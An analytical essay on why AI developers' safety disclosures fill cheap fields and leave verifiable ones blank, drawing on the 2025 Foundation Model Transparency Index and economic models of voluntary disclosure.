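# Why safety documentation fills its cheapest fields and skips the verifiable ones

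## What disclosure templates ask for, and what makes an answer cheap or verifiable

A disclosure template is a fixed list of questions that an organisation answers in public or to a regulator, because the law requires it or because someone has asked. Each question, with the space for its answer, is a field. Clinical trials, company accounts and AI models all have such templates, and people who study the completed ones repeatedly complain that organisations supply policies and general statements but leave out the test results, methods and figures that an outsider could check.

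Google's answers to two questions show the difference between naming risks and letting outsiders repeat the tests for them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) applied the same hundred questions to thirteen developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which other firms build products. One question was which risks the developer had considered. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google listed six kinds of harmful content, from child sexual abuse to bad medical advice, and four larger dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and models that deceive their makers (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, *Google Transparency Report*). Another question was whether outsiders could get the code and prompts to repeat the developer's risk tests. Google replied that it does not publicly disclose them.

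IBM listed seven risks for its Granite models. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives a score for each, between 0.81 and 0.87, where higher is safer, and links to the test prompts with a snippet of code. The models are free to download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the test and check IBM's scores. IBM also says that an average below 0.8 delays a release. Nine of the thirteen companies listed their risks, but only IBM published a risk test that others could repeat.

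IBM gave its readers a way to check whether its claims are wrong, and Google did not. That doesn't make IBM's account of danger better. Its list of seven risks doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, which are on Google's list, and IBM's own research arm publishes the test.

Those readers need different things. A firm choosing a model to build on wants to know what risks it would take on. Regulators need evidence for rules and enforcement, and researchers need methods they can repeat. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, point out that one document rarely serves everybody, since a benchmark score that helps a customer may mean little to an investor. They borrow from financial reporting the idea of material information, which is roughly anything whose omission could change the main readers' decisions. Courts also read these documents, usually later,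 when an old answer becomes evidence for or against the organisation that gave it.

The best-known disclosure template in AI is the model card, a structured document describing a model, its uses, tests and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a record of one or two pages, after researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The card has nine sections. The paper's main demand is for separate test results for different groups of people, for example by age, sex or skin type, which can be checked. The original proposal was lenient about other information. It concedes that training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and it assured companies that they did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques in the section on basic model details.

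A system card is the longer safety and capability report that a developer publishes with a major AI model or product. Meta formalised the idea, arguing that risk arises in the whole product, not just the model, and OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards for their leading models. No standard fixes the contents, as Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) complain in *Blueprints of Trust*, so developers largely choose which questions they answer.

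In a transparency index, outsiders choose a list of items and score organisations by how many they make public. The index by Wan and colleagues awards one point or none for each item, with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers thirty AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, under six headings that include evaluation and safety.

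### Cost and checking

The usual complaint about safety documentation confuses two properties of a field. A field is cheap if an organisation can answer it with little work and little risk to itself, and verifiable if an outsider could test the answer and find out if it's false. Verifiable fields are often not cheap, because making a claim that others can refute is risky, but enough fields are both or neither that the distinction matters.

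| | An outsider can test the answer | An outsider cannot test the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to answer** | Terms of use | A statement of principles |
| **Costly to answer** | Reproducible test code | A long account of internal deliberation |

Terms of use take almost no work to disclose, because lawyers write them anyway, and a customer can compare the published text with the contract on offer. The name of a web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, is similarly easy to disclose and check. Google publishes the name of its crawler, and site owners can look for it in their server logs.

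A statement of principles is just as easy to write, but no observation would contradict it. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, tells all the companies to "move beyond high-level existential-safety statements" and produce concrete safeguards backed by evidence.

Test code is hard to publish. Engineers have to clean it up, the result may be embarrassing, and publication can spoil the test. Google withholds its safety prompts even from the team that builds the model, so that nobody tunes the model to them, and publishing them online would raise the same concern. An honest history of how a company decided to release a model would also be hard to produce. It would take weeks of interviews and legal review, and readers could verify almost none of it.

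Complaints about safety documentation tend to contrast a published statement of principles with missing test code. Test code takes more work to provide and is also easier to check, so this comparison can't show which difference explains why it is missing. Terms of use and the account of deliberation make a better comparison, because terms of use take less work but are easier to check. An organisation that only avoids work will publish its terms of use and skip the account, while one that only avoids checks should do the opposite. All thirteen companies in the index publish their terms of use, so they don't avoid all checks, though a check on terms of use poses little risk to them.

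Checkability also comes in degrees. IBM reports that one of its Granite models took 832,102 hours of chip time to train, and 757 megawatt-hours of electricity. An outsider can redo the sum from IBM's own figures for power per chip and data-centre overhead:

832,102 hours × 0.7 kW × 1.3 ≈ 757,000 kWh

The arithmetic is correct, but the reported hours could still be wrong. The same outsider might notice that IBM also describes the job as 768 chips over 120 days, which would be about 2.2 million chip-hours if every chip ran the whole time. There may well be an innocent explanation, such as idle time, but a company that published no figures would not have to explain the difference.

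### Five explanations for a blank

Lack of time is the simplest explanation for blank fields. One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report. If time is the reason, companies should skip the fields that take longest to answer, whether or not anyone could check the answers. Test code and accounts of deliberation would both be missing, small teams would leave more fields blank than large ones, and companies would answer a field once software could fill it in automatically. Lack of time is a poor explanation when a company withholds a number it very probably has. Google must know roughly how much data it used to train Gemini, but when asked for the amount of each type of data to one significant figure, it wrote "We do not disclose this."

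Perhaps, then, organisations fear what a check would find. In that case blanks should gather wherever an outsider could show an answer to be wrong or unflattering, even if the answer is one line long, and prose that nobody can test should flourish at any length. Organisations with good results have less to fear, so the ones that publish should look better than the rest if somebody later tests them all. (In theory readers should treat silence as a bad sign; often they don't.)

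If legal exposure explained the blanks, they would follow a different pattern, depending on the field's subject. Wan and colleagues suggest that customers harmed by the risks a company reports could sue it, and that copyright suits discourage companies from describing their training data. They offer these as likely motives and did not measure them. Companies would leave fields empty where somebody is suing or might, and fill them where an answer helps a defendant. Completed terms-of-use fields fit this pattern, because the terms set out how liability passes between developer and user. Companies would also leave out their account of deliberation, which fear of outside checks wouldn't explain. A reader can't test the sentence "we discussed this risk and released anyway", but a court can order the company to produce the minutes. The blanks would also vary with the law, with fewer where companies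 can be penalized for not disclosing.

Companies often cite competition as a reason for withholding information. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 openly left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset, and *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* cites this example alongside the common claim that such details are proprietary. Google told the 2025 index that disclosing the cost of building Gemini would expose its "research investments and product roadmaps to competitors". If competition is the real reason, companies should withhold the details that would help a rival build a model (data, compute, architecture, cost) but still publish safety results, since a rival can't use a failure rate to build one. The security argument is similar but concerns attackers instead of competitors. Google and Anthropic both use it to explain some blank fields, but they don't seem to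 apply it very consistently, since both describe how they protect their models from theft.

Companies that withhold information from rivals should still share it with a regulator that can keep it confidential. Google and other companies had pledged to share with their home governments what they could not share publicly. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would not answer direct questions about whether it had submitted the model to American or British government evaluators. In its later answers to the index, Google mentioned testing by "a government body" but did not name it.

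Some fields are blank because the information does not exist. IBM said it had not measured how much Granite 3's training data overlapped with its test questions, an overlap that would inflate the model's scores. No other company in the index gave the figure either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy or explainability over time. Blanks of this sort should appear in everyone's answers, even those of the most forthcoming organisations and on harmless subjects, and should disappear once somebody devises a way to measure what is missing.

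When one company answers a question, that is strong evidence against another's claim that the information is unavailable. Google wrote that precise and consistent measurement of training energy was "not technically feasible yet", but an estimate to one significant figure was acceptable, and IBM produced one by multiplying three numbers. Missing information is also the explanation most likely to hide a different reason for not answering. A company that worries about a lawsuit or a bad result can decline to run the test, then truthfully report that it has no result.

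More than one of these explanations can apply to the same blank field, and some fields don't help tell them apart. Training data is laborious to document, the subject of lawsuits and valuable to competitors, so nearly every explanation would account for a blank there. A blank is far more informative when the field asks for the failure rate from a safety test the company has already run, because that figure takes a minute to type and helps a competitor very little. The main remaining explanations are that the company fears having the figure checked or fears being sued.

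### Three kinds of missing answer

An omission is a field that an organisation leaves blank or answers so vaguely that the question stays open. Blanks without explanation, such as Google's refusal to give the size of its dataset, are the easiest to see and count. Google gives a reason for some of its other blanks, such as security or competition. The index gives no point for most of these either, but readers can dispute the reason.

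Boilerplate is an answer so general that it would fit almost any organisation, so readers learn nothing about this one. Google gave the same sentence about "a large-scale, diverse collection of data" when asked how it acquires data, which user data it trains on, and what mix of subjects the data covers. Someone counting only filled boxes would give credit for all three answers. Earlier editions of the index had this weakness and gave points for capability descriptions as broad as "text generation". In 2025 Wan and colleagues tightened the question, so developers must now list the capabilities they specifically worked on in the later stages of training.

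A specific claim with no evidence behind it is harder to spot. Asked for the results of its risk tests, Google pointed to its model card, which contained results for the four larger dangers. For the everyday harms, it relied partly on a manual review, which "confirmed losses were overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". This claim is about one particular model and may be true, but Google's answer doesn't give the number of losses, the share that were false positives, or the reviewers' threshold for "egregious". The scorers gave no point because most of the listed risks had no precise figures. A hurried reader could easily mistake the claim for a test result, since it describes a review and its findings.

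## Why silence often goes unpunished

A company gains by hiding a test result only if readers assume the result was better than it was. In 1981 two economists showed that sensible readers wouldn't assume this, and that under certain conditions their suspicion would lead every seller except the worst to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may keep quiet or be vague, but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards. A box labelled "at least six apples" therefore holds exactly six, and a box with no label is empty, because a seller with more apples would have promised more and charged more.

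The same reasoning applies to a whole market. Suppose that firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each firm knows its own quality and can publish it for free. Readers value a firm at its published quality if there is one, and otherwise at the average quality of all the silent firms. When every firm is silent, that average is 50, so every firm above 50 does better by publishing. The remaining silent firms average 25, so those above 25 publish too. The average then drops to 12.5, then 6.25, and after three more rounds it is below 1.

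The process can stop only at a cut-off where the last firm to publish is indifferent. If T is the cut-off, silent firms average half of T, so the condition is:

T = T ÷ 2

Only T = 0 satisfies the condition. Readers can also follow the reasoning to its end without waiting for the rounds and treat a missing answer as the worst possible one, which is called an adverse inference. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

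Taken at face value, the argument implies that the verifiable fields in safety documentation should be full, because it applies only to claims that an outsider can check. Yet people complain that these are the fields left empty. Grossman's example of a claim outside the theory is a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Best" is too vague to refute, so a bad doctor can make the claim as easily as a good one, and it is worthless to a patient. A statement of principles has the same defect. Grossman thought that sellers who couldn't prove their quality might guarantee the outcome instead, like a lawyer who charges much less if he loses the case, and he was surprised that sellers didn't offer more warranties.

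He also concluded that a law requiring disclosure adds nothing where disclosure is free, since sellers will disclose anyway. But he told readers to treat this conclusion "with extreme caution", because the theorem fails when disclosure has a cost.

### A cost of publishing

Robert Verrecchia worked out the costly case in 1983, and Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out a simplified version. The cost may be the work of producing and verifying a figure, or the value of the information to rivals. Suppose that publishing costs 10 on the same scale as quality. A firm at the cut-off gets T minus 10 if it publishes and half of T if it doesn't:

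T − 10 = T ÷ 2, so T = 20

Firms with quality below 20 stay silent, and readers correctly value them at 10, their average quality. A firm of quality 19 would gain 9 points by proving its quality, but the proof would cost more than that. Doubling the cost doubles the cut-off, and at a cost of 50 or more no firm publishes anything.

Readers in this market are fully suspicious and are not fooled on average. Firms as a group lose by publishing. Readers value the average firm at 50 whether or not anyone discloses, but four fifths of firms pay 10 each to set themselves apart, which lowers the average to 42 after costs. Smith notes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose, although the public might still benefit from the information. Something similar may explain why companies jointly resist a new template even when the better ones would look good on it.

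*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's later result that firms facing a fixed disclosure cost disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding a precise figure harms them more. A recognised safety test with a small margin of error should therefore be harder to leave out than a rough one.

Representing competition as a single fixed cost is crude, since some news helps rivals and some discourages them. In Smith's examples, a firm wants to announce its own technical progress, which discourages rivals, but wants to hide strong demand for a product that several firms sell, which could attract a new entrant. A low failure rate on a safety test seems closer to technical progress, unless publishing it also reveals how the company achieved it. Anyone who claims that competition justifies a blank field therefore needs to explain what a rival would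 do with the answer.

### Firms with nothing to report

Milgrom assumed that a buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) wanted to explain why managers withhold information that competitors couldn't use, such as earnings forecasts. In his model, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none, so readers can't tell them from managers who are hiding bad news.

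Suppose that half of all firms have no results, and that publishing is free. Of every 100 firms, 50 have nothing to report, and their true quality averages 50. Among the other 50, those below the cut-off hide their results. There are T ÷ 2 of them, and their quality also averages T ÷ 2. At the cut-off, a firm's quality equals the average of everyone who is silent:

T = (50 × 50 + T/2 × T/2) ÷ (50 + T/2), so T ≈ 41

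About 71 firms in 100 are now silent, and only 21 of them are hiding anything. Readers value those 21 far more highly than they deserve and mark the 50 honest firms down from 50 to 41. The honest firms would welcome a credible way to say "not tested".

Even a few firms with no results make it possible for others to hide bad ones. If only a tenth of firms have no results, the cut-off below which firms stay silent is still about 24, and more than twice as many firms hide bad results as have no results at all.

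Dye's model also applies to companies that choose not to run a test. In this market a free test can only help a firm, since it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. If half the firms lack results, readers would value a firm at about 59 on average if it ran the test, compared with 41 if it didn't. A company that still declines to test presumably finds testing expensive or expects a bad result to become public anyway, perhaps in court.

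Smith suggests that a cost of disclosure is the likelier explanation for silence when managers plainly have the information. The lecture cites research by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021) on conference calls, where managers sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, locations or times. It also cites research by others on firms that redact contracts before filing them. Drug trials fit Dye's model better, because outsiders don't know when results will arrive. By this test, cost in the broad sense, including legal risk, explains Google's refusal to say how much data it used for Gemini. Either model could explain a missing score on an unusual safety test.

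According to Smith, real managers also forecast poor earnings more often than these models can explain. Smith suggests that some want a reputation for candour, while others fear lawsuits for announcing bad news late. Both motives depend on the truth eventually becoming public, as a company's earnings do, whereas a failure rate from an internal safety test may never become public.

### Readers who are too trusting

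Costs and missing information leave gaps even when every reader reasons perfectly. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests whether people do reason this way, using a laboratory game. A sender learns a secret number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent. Lying is impossible and showing the number is free. The receiver then guesses the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high one. A sender with a 5 should therefore show it, which gives a sender with a 4 reason to show it too, and so on down until silence means 1.

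Senders showed the good numbers and withheld the bad ones. Those who told the experimenters they expected receivers to guess generously withheld more, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Their guesses matched what they told the experimenters they believed, so they weren't just being careless. If receivers guess 2 when they see nothing, a sender with a 1 gains by keeping quiet and a sender with a 2 loses nothing.

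Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers got no repeated feedback. People who read safety documentation seldom get any feedback, because nobody later tells them what number belonged in the blank. Receivers in the game know what kind of information the sender is hiding and that the sender has it. Readers of a safety report often know neither, which should make it even harder for them to draw the right conclusion.

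A modest amount of misplaced trust changes the cut-off a great deal. Return to the firms spread from 0 to 100, all with results, and suppose that half of readers assume a silent firm is average, at 50, while the other half work out the true average of the silent firms. If a firm cares about the mean of all its readers' valuations, silence is worth 25 from the trusting half plus a quarter of T from the rest. With a publishing cost of 10:

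T − 10 = 25 + T ÷ 4, so T ≈ 47

| Market | Firms with results stay silent below | Average valuation of a silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| Free to publish, all readers suspicious | 0 | 0 |
| Publishing costs 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Half of readers trusting, free to publish | 33 | 33 |
| Half of readers trusting, publishing costs 10 | 47 | 37 |
| Half of firms have no results, free to publish | 41 | 41 |

When disclosing results has a cost and some readers are trusting, nearly half of firms hide their results, and readers overvalue those firms by about 13 points on average. Suspicious readers judge the silent firms correctly but can't correct the trusting readers. The result would differ for a company with one large customer, or one that needs a regulator's approval. If that customer or regulator is suspicious, the public's assumptions hardly matter.

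A sender who is required to answer can still make the answer hard to read. In *Complex Disclosure* (2018), the same three economists ran an experiment in which senders had to report their information truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose a complex report more than half the time. This benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing complex reports. The analysis suggests that receivers may not realise that senders use complexity on purpose, or may overrate their own ability to work through it.

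Complexity in the laboratory was unnecessary by design, but some complexity in real reports is useful. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* models a manager who can use a complex statement, which only sophisticated investors can follow, either to convey more precise information or to reduce what investors understand. The American Accounting Association (2017) describes an experiment with 203 people recruited online, who relied more on outside information when reports were hard to read. This at least partly offset the obfuscation. But a customer who can't follow a company's account of its own unpublished safety test usually has no outside information.

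The law can also make reports harder to read. Grossman warned that when buyers can sue over any undisclosed material fact, sellers protect themselves by disclosing an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, until buyers can no longer use the documents to tell good sellers from bad. A company worried about lawsuits may therefore write too much in one field and leave another blank.

### Many fields and one score

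The models so far concern a single fact. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that a real company has many pieces of news, and that whether it discloses one depends on what else it knows or may soon learn. Milgrom had already studied a simple case, in which a salesman has more facts than the buyer can take in and so reports the most favourable ones. A buyer with time for ten facts out of a hundred sees the best ten. The buyer can infer that the other ninety are no better than the worst of those ten, but can't hold their absence against the salesman, because even an excellent product would leave ninety facts unreported.

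A disclosure template should help, since someone other than the company chooses the questions. Grossman made a similar point about buyers. If they know which few facts matter, they can ask for them, and a seller's refusal then reveals that the answer is unfavorable. But a template with a hundred fields weakens this advantage, because few readers will study a hundred answers from each of a dozen companies. Many will look instead at the number of filled fields, which doesn't show which answers are missing. A company that publishes its principles and a list of risks gets the same score, two, as one that publishes test results and the code to repeat them.

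Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how such a count affects effort. They ask why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage when standard theory recommends paying for performance. Part of their answer is that most jobs consist of several tasks, and an employer can measure only some of them. Paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend less time on curiosity or clear speech, which the tests don't cover. A flat wage can therefore be better than a strong reward for only the measured tasks.

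A completeness score gives credit for any filled field, however little the answer tells a reader. This can draw time away from testing, especially when one small team must both write the statement of principles and run the tests. In a large company, lawyers write the statement and engineers run the tests, so the two tasks hardly compete for time. Even there, a respectable score may reduce the pressure to publish information that is harder to produce.

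To illustrate the incentives with made-up numbers, suppose a template has four fields and a company gains 3 points of reputation for each one it fills. The total downside of answering includes the labour, the legal risk, the help to rivals and the risk that somebody finds the answer wrong. For now, suppose also that scorers accept only real answers.

| Field | Total cost | Net gain from filling it | No charge for a blank | Charge of 4 | Charge of 7 |
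|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | 1 | 2 | Filled | Filled | Filled |
| Risk list | 1.5 | 1.5 | Filled | Filled | Filled |
| Test results | 6 | −3 | Blank | Filled | Filled |
| Rerunnable code | 9 | −6 | Blank | Blank | Filled |

Without a charge for blank fields, the company fills only the first two. With a charge of 4 per blank, it also publishes the test results, because it loses 3 by publishing them and 4 by leaving them out. It would lose 6 by publishing the code, so it withholds the code until the charge reaches 7. The charge could be a fine or a lower rating from readers. A regulator could also set a penalty default, an unfavourable value that applies until the company supplies the real one.

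The company must also be unable to refuse the template. With no charge, it gains 3.5 overall from the template. With a charge of 4, it loses 3.5, so if the template is voluntary and there is no penalty for refusing it, the company will refuse it entirely and readers will lose the risk list as well.

Which remedies work depends on what makes up the total cost of 6 for test results. If labour accounts for 5 of the 6, software that fills in the field automatically will get the results published without any charge. If labour accounts for only half a point and the rest is fear of lawsuits or of being found wrong, the same software will change nothing.

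Penalizing blanks doesn't work if scorers accept vague answers. Suppose a vague answer takes 1 point of effort to write and counts as filled. The company then gains 2 points on every field and scores four out of four. It even replaces the risk list with something vaguer, because that saves half a point of effort. Raising the penalty to 7, or to 700, has no effect because no fields are blank.

Scorers will catch some vague answers and miss others. Suppose they treat each one they catch as a blank. If the penalty for a blank is 4, a company that gives a vague answer in the test-results field gains 2 if scorers miss it and loses 5 if they catch it. Publishing the real results always loses the company 3, so it does better to publish only if scorers catch more than five in seven vague answers. Raising the penalty to 7 lowers that threshold to one in two for the test results, but scorers would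 still have to catch more than four in five vague answers about the code.

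## What thirteen AI companies disclose: the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores thirteen companies on a hundred yes-or-no items each, so its scorers had to tell real answers from vague ones 1,300 times. Thirty-four items concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and thirty-six concern what happens once people use it. Two team members scored every item separately, and Wan and colleagues report that they agreed 89.4% of the time. Two people awarding the same share of points at random would agree a little over half the time, so the criteria are evidently clear enough for trained readers to apply consistently, though they may still be the wrong criteria.

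The team has gathered its answers differently in each edition. In October 2023 it scored ten companies on the public information it could find, and they averaged 37. For the May 2024 edition it asked companies to write their own reports, which could include new information. Fourteen companies wrote one, and the average rose to 58. In 2025 the team approached 23 companies, and only seven agreed to report. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists six more companies whose reports the team wrote itself. An AI agent helped with the search. For the average company, it found something extra on 13 items and missed something on eight, so a blank in one of these six reports may mean only that nobody found the answer.

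All thirteen companies then saw their draft scores and could reply. The replies, along with a few corrections for consistency, raised the average by 9.71 points to 40.69. A company that supplies ten or so missing answers after a few emails probably had no strong reason to withhold them. Lack of time or a misread question explains those blanks fairly well. The blanks that remained after the replies are better evidence of reluctance to disclose.

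| Company | Score | Who wrote the first report | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company | Businesses |
| Writer | 72 | Company | Businesses |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company | Businesses |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team | Both |
| Google | 41 | Company | Both |
| Amazon | 39 | Company | Businesses |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | Both |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team | Both |
| Meta | 31 | Company | Consumers |
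| Alibaba | 26 | Index team | Both |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team | Both |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team | Consumers |
| xAI | 14 | Index team | Both |

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives two scores for Anthropic, 43 and 46, and two for Meta, 28 and 31. The higher figures are right. The item scores in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* add up to 46, and the thirteen companies' totals average 40.69 only if Meta's is 31.

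### Lists, results and repeatable tests

Several items form sequences that require increasingly detailed disclosure about the same subject. A company can list the risks it considered, publish test results for them, and then release the code and prompts so outsiders can repeat the tests. There are similar sequences for the model's abilities and for mitigations, which are steps a company takes to reduce a risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests.

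| Subject | Companies that give a list | Companies that publish test results | Companies whose tests outsiders can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Abilities | 7 | 12 | 2 |

Disclosure of risks and mitigations follows the pattern that critics complain about, in which fewer companies disclose information at each step. Eight companies list mitigations, and five of them say which risk each one addresses. The pattern doesn't hold for abilities. Every company except Midjourney publishes ability scores, but only seven say which abilities they deliberately trained for. So AI companies are quite willing to run tests and publish precise figures when the figures help sell the model.

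This makes lack of time a weak explanation for why twelve companies publish ability results but only four publish risk results. The scorers didn't insist on the risk tests that need expensive specialists, and the sample answer they gave companies covers five risks with one public benchmark. Competition is also a weak explanation, since a rival learns more from a coding score than from a refusal rate. The remaining explanations are fear of an unflattering result and fear of being sued over it. Wan and colleagues lean towards fear of lawsuits, but these counts fit both.

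Some of the gap comes from the scoring rules. For abilities, the scorers accepted any clear evaluation of several abilities, even an incomplete one. For risks, they required figures on most of the risks the company had listed. Google published results for its four larger risks but got no point because it had also listed six kinds of harmful content. If it had listed only those four, it would probably have passed. A rule like this oddly penalizes a company for naming more risks than it has measured.

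Ten of the twelve companies that publish ability scores don't release what an outsider would need to reproduce them, even when the subject is harmless. Anthropic says it keeps some risk tests private because they contain dangerous information, and because a published test may end up in training data and spoil future results. The first reason applies to a test about bioweapons but not to a mathematics test, and a mathematics score is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

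Anthropic replied on this item that it uses standard benchmarks, which anyone can find online. The scorers pointed out that Anthropic had added instructions to one benchmark telling Claude to make better use of its reasoning, and that it hadn't released the exact code and prompts. Details like that can change a score. A company might withhold them because tidying up the code is tedious, because rivals would copy a useful prompt, or because somebody else might run the test and get a lower score, though legal exposure is at most a minor reason.

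The rule for repeatable tests is also strict because it covers all of a company's risk tests. Anthropic used some public tests, including a well-known test of bias, but got no credit for them. Outsiders may therefore still be able to check some of the risk results from the three companies that failed.

To show that a mitigation works, a company has to test the model with and without it. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI do this. Anthropic reran its biology prompts with new safeguards on Claude Opus 4, and the safeguards blocked every harmful response. Publishing the comparison takes more work than publishing a list of mitigations and shows readers how the model behaves unprotected, so few companies would do it whether they lacked time or feared bad results. No company publishes the code to repeat such a comparison. Anthropic objected that this item duplicates the one on risk tests. The two do overlap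 heavily, though IBM passed one and failed the other.

IBM hadn't measured the overlap between its training data and test questions, and none of the other companies reports it. Developers could measure it, since they hold their own training data and the team's sample answer describes a simple method, counting matching runs of words. But a company with good scores has a strong reason not to, because overlap would cast doubt on those scores.

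### Computing power and trade secrets

All thirteen companies publish terms of use and a change log, a dated list of new features and fixes. Neither document helps much in telling the explanations apart. A change log takes little work, helps no rival and creates little legal risk, and customers can check it by using the product.

Nine of the thirteen companies name the owner of the computers they used to train their model, and seven of those nine own the machines themselves. Only IBM and Writer disclose how much computation the final training run used. Lack of time or information is a poor explanation for the difference. Either answer fits on one line, and the scorers accept an estimate of computation to one significant figure, which a company that has planned and paid for a training run can surely supply. Fear of being checked is not a much better explanation, because outsiders would struggle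 to prove the figure wrong for a model they can't inspect.

Competition best explains this omission. Google argues that the figure "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" when combined with details of the model's design and data. Wan and colleagues add that developers disclose the least about computation for the models thought to have used the most. IBM and Writer have less to protect. IBM says its 8-billion-parameter model cost $10 million in total, and Writer says its model cost $7–8 million.

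Anthropic also appeals to competition, using the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the hundred items. One of them is the water used in training. The sample answer calculates water from energy and energy from computation, so a rival could work backwards from the water figure to the computation. But repeating one boilerplate sentence for 27 items doesn't show readers which answers a rival could actually use. Amazon acknowledges that it doesn't disclose 33 items. Google does the same for 30 but sometimes gives a more specific reason, such as the risk that someone who knows its data sources could poison them with harmful material. None of the reasons the paper reports for these blanks involves lawsuits, though a company worried about lawsuits would be unlikely to say so.

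OpenAI and Anthropic come close to the pattern that rivalry predicts, with little about how they build their models and much more about safety. Three developers that let anyone download their models do nearly the opposite:

| Company | Points for model information (of 4) | Points for risks (of 5) | Points for mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 1 | 1 |
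| Meta | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have the emptiest safety fields in the table. Competition can't explain this, because rivals can already examine these companies' models, which leaves few design secrets to protect. The companies may have run fewer safety tests or seen nothing to gain from reporting them. The Index team wrote the reports for DeepSeek and Alibaba and may have missed something, but Meta wrote its own.

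### Did transparency really fall?

Stanford HAI announced the results in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average score fell from 58 to about 41, but the team had changed both the questions and the companies. Only nine of the hundred items stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. It tightened some of these so that answers such as "text generation" no longer earn a point.

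The change in which companies were scored matters even more. Of the nine companies scored in both years, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and the other four lost fewer than ten each. On average, the nine fell by about 6 points. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, while the published means imply that the five companies that left the index averaged more than 60 in 2024. About two thirds of the fall in the average score therefore comes from scoring a different group of companies.

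Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship model changed from one that anyone could download to one that it keeps private. The missing report matters a great deal for questions about data and computing. On 59% of them, only companies that wrote their own reports scored, often because the information had never been public. Mistral's score on the data and computing questions fell by 15 points, to zero. Some of that fall is due to the missing report, and some may be due to new secrecy.

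The best evidence that companies are actually disclosing less comes from those that answered a question in 2024 but not in 2025, even though the question hadn't changed. AI21 Labs had reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but no longer discloses the size of its training data. OpenAI no longer names Microsoft Azure as the owner of the computers it uses. Meta still discloses the type of chip it used, but not the number. These companies had already produced the answers, so lack of information can't explain why they stopped, and lack of time is a poor explanation for omitting an answer as short as "Microsoft Azure". Wan and colleagues connect the change to AI turning from a research field into a commercial market, which is consistent with competition being the cause.

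So some companies did become more secretive, but the 17-point drop is not a measure of how much.

### IBM and the companies that sell to businesses

IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. The company got all 34 points for what goes into a model, and on six items it was the only one to disclose enough to earn the point. Some of its answers are short. It got the point for explaining how it acquires data with one sentence naming four methods. Many of its answers follow the format of Stanford CRFM's samples, which suggests that someone at IBM read the instructions closely and wrote the answers to satisfy them.

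IBM also expects disclosure to help it sell. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, Heiko Ludwig, who manages data platforms for IBM's Granite models, describes the pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask where the data came from and what the tests found, questions that ordinary chatbot users seldom ask.

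Selling to businesses plausibly raises a company's score, but the index provides only modest evidence for this. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses average 68, the seven that serve both markets average 30, and the two consumer companies average 22.5. However, all four business sellers wrote their own reports, while the index team wrote the reports for five of the seven companies that serve both markets. Amazon, a business seller by the team's definition, scored 39, about the same as Google and OpenAI, which serve both markets and also wrote their own reports. The business sellers' higher average therefore comes from the other three, none of which was training the largest models.

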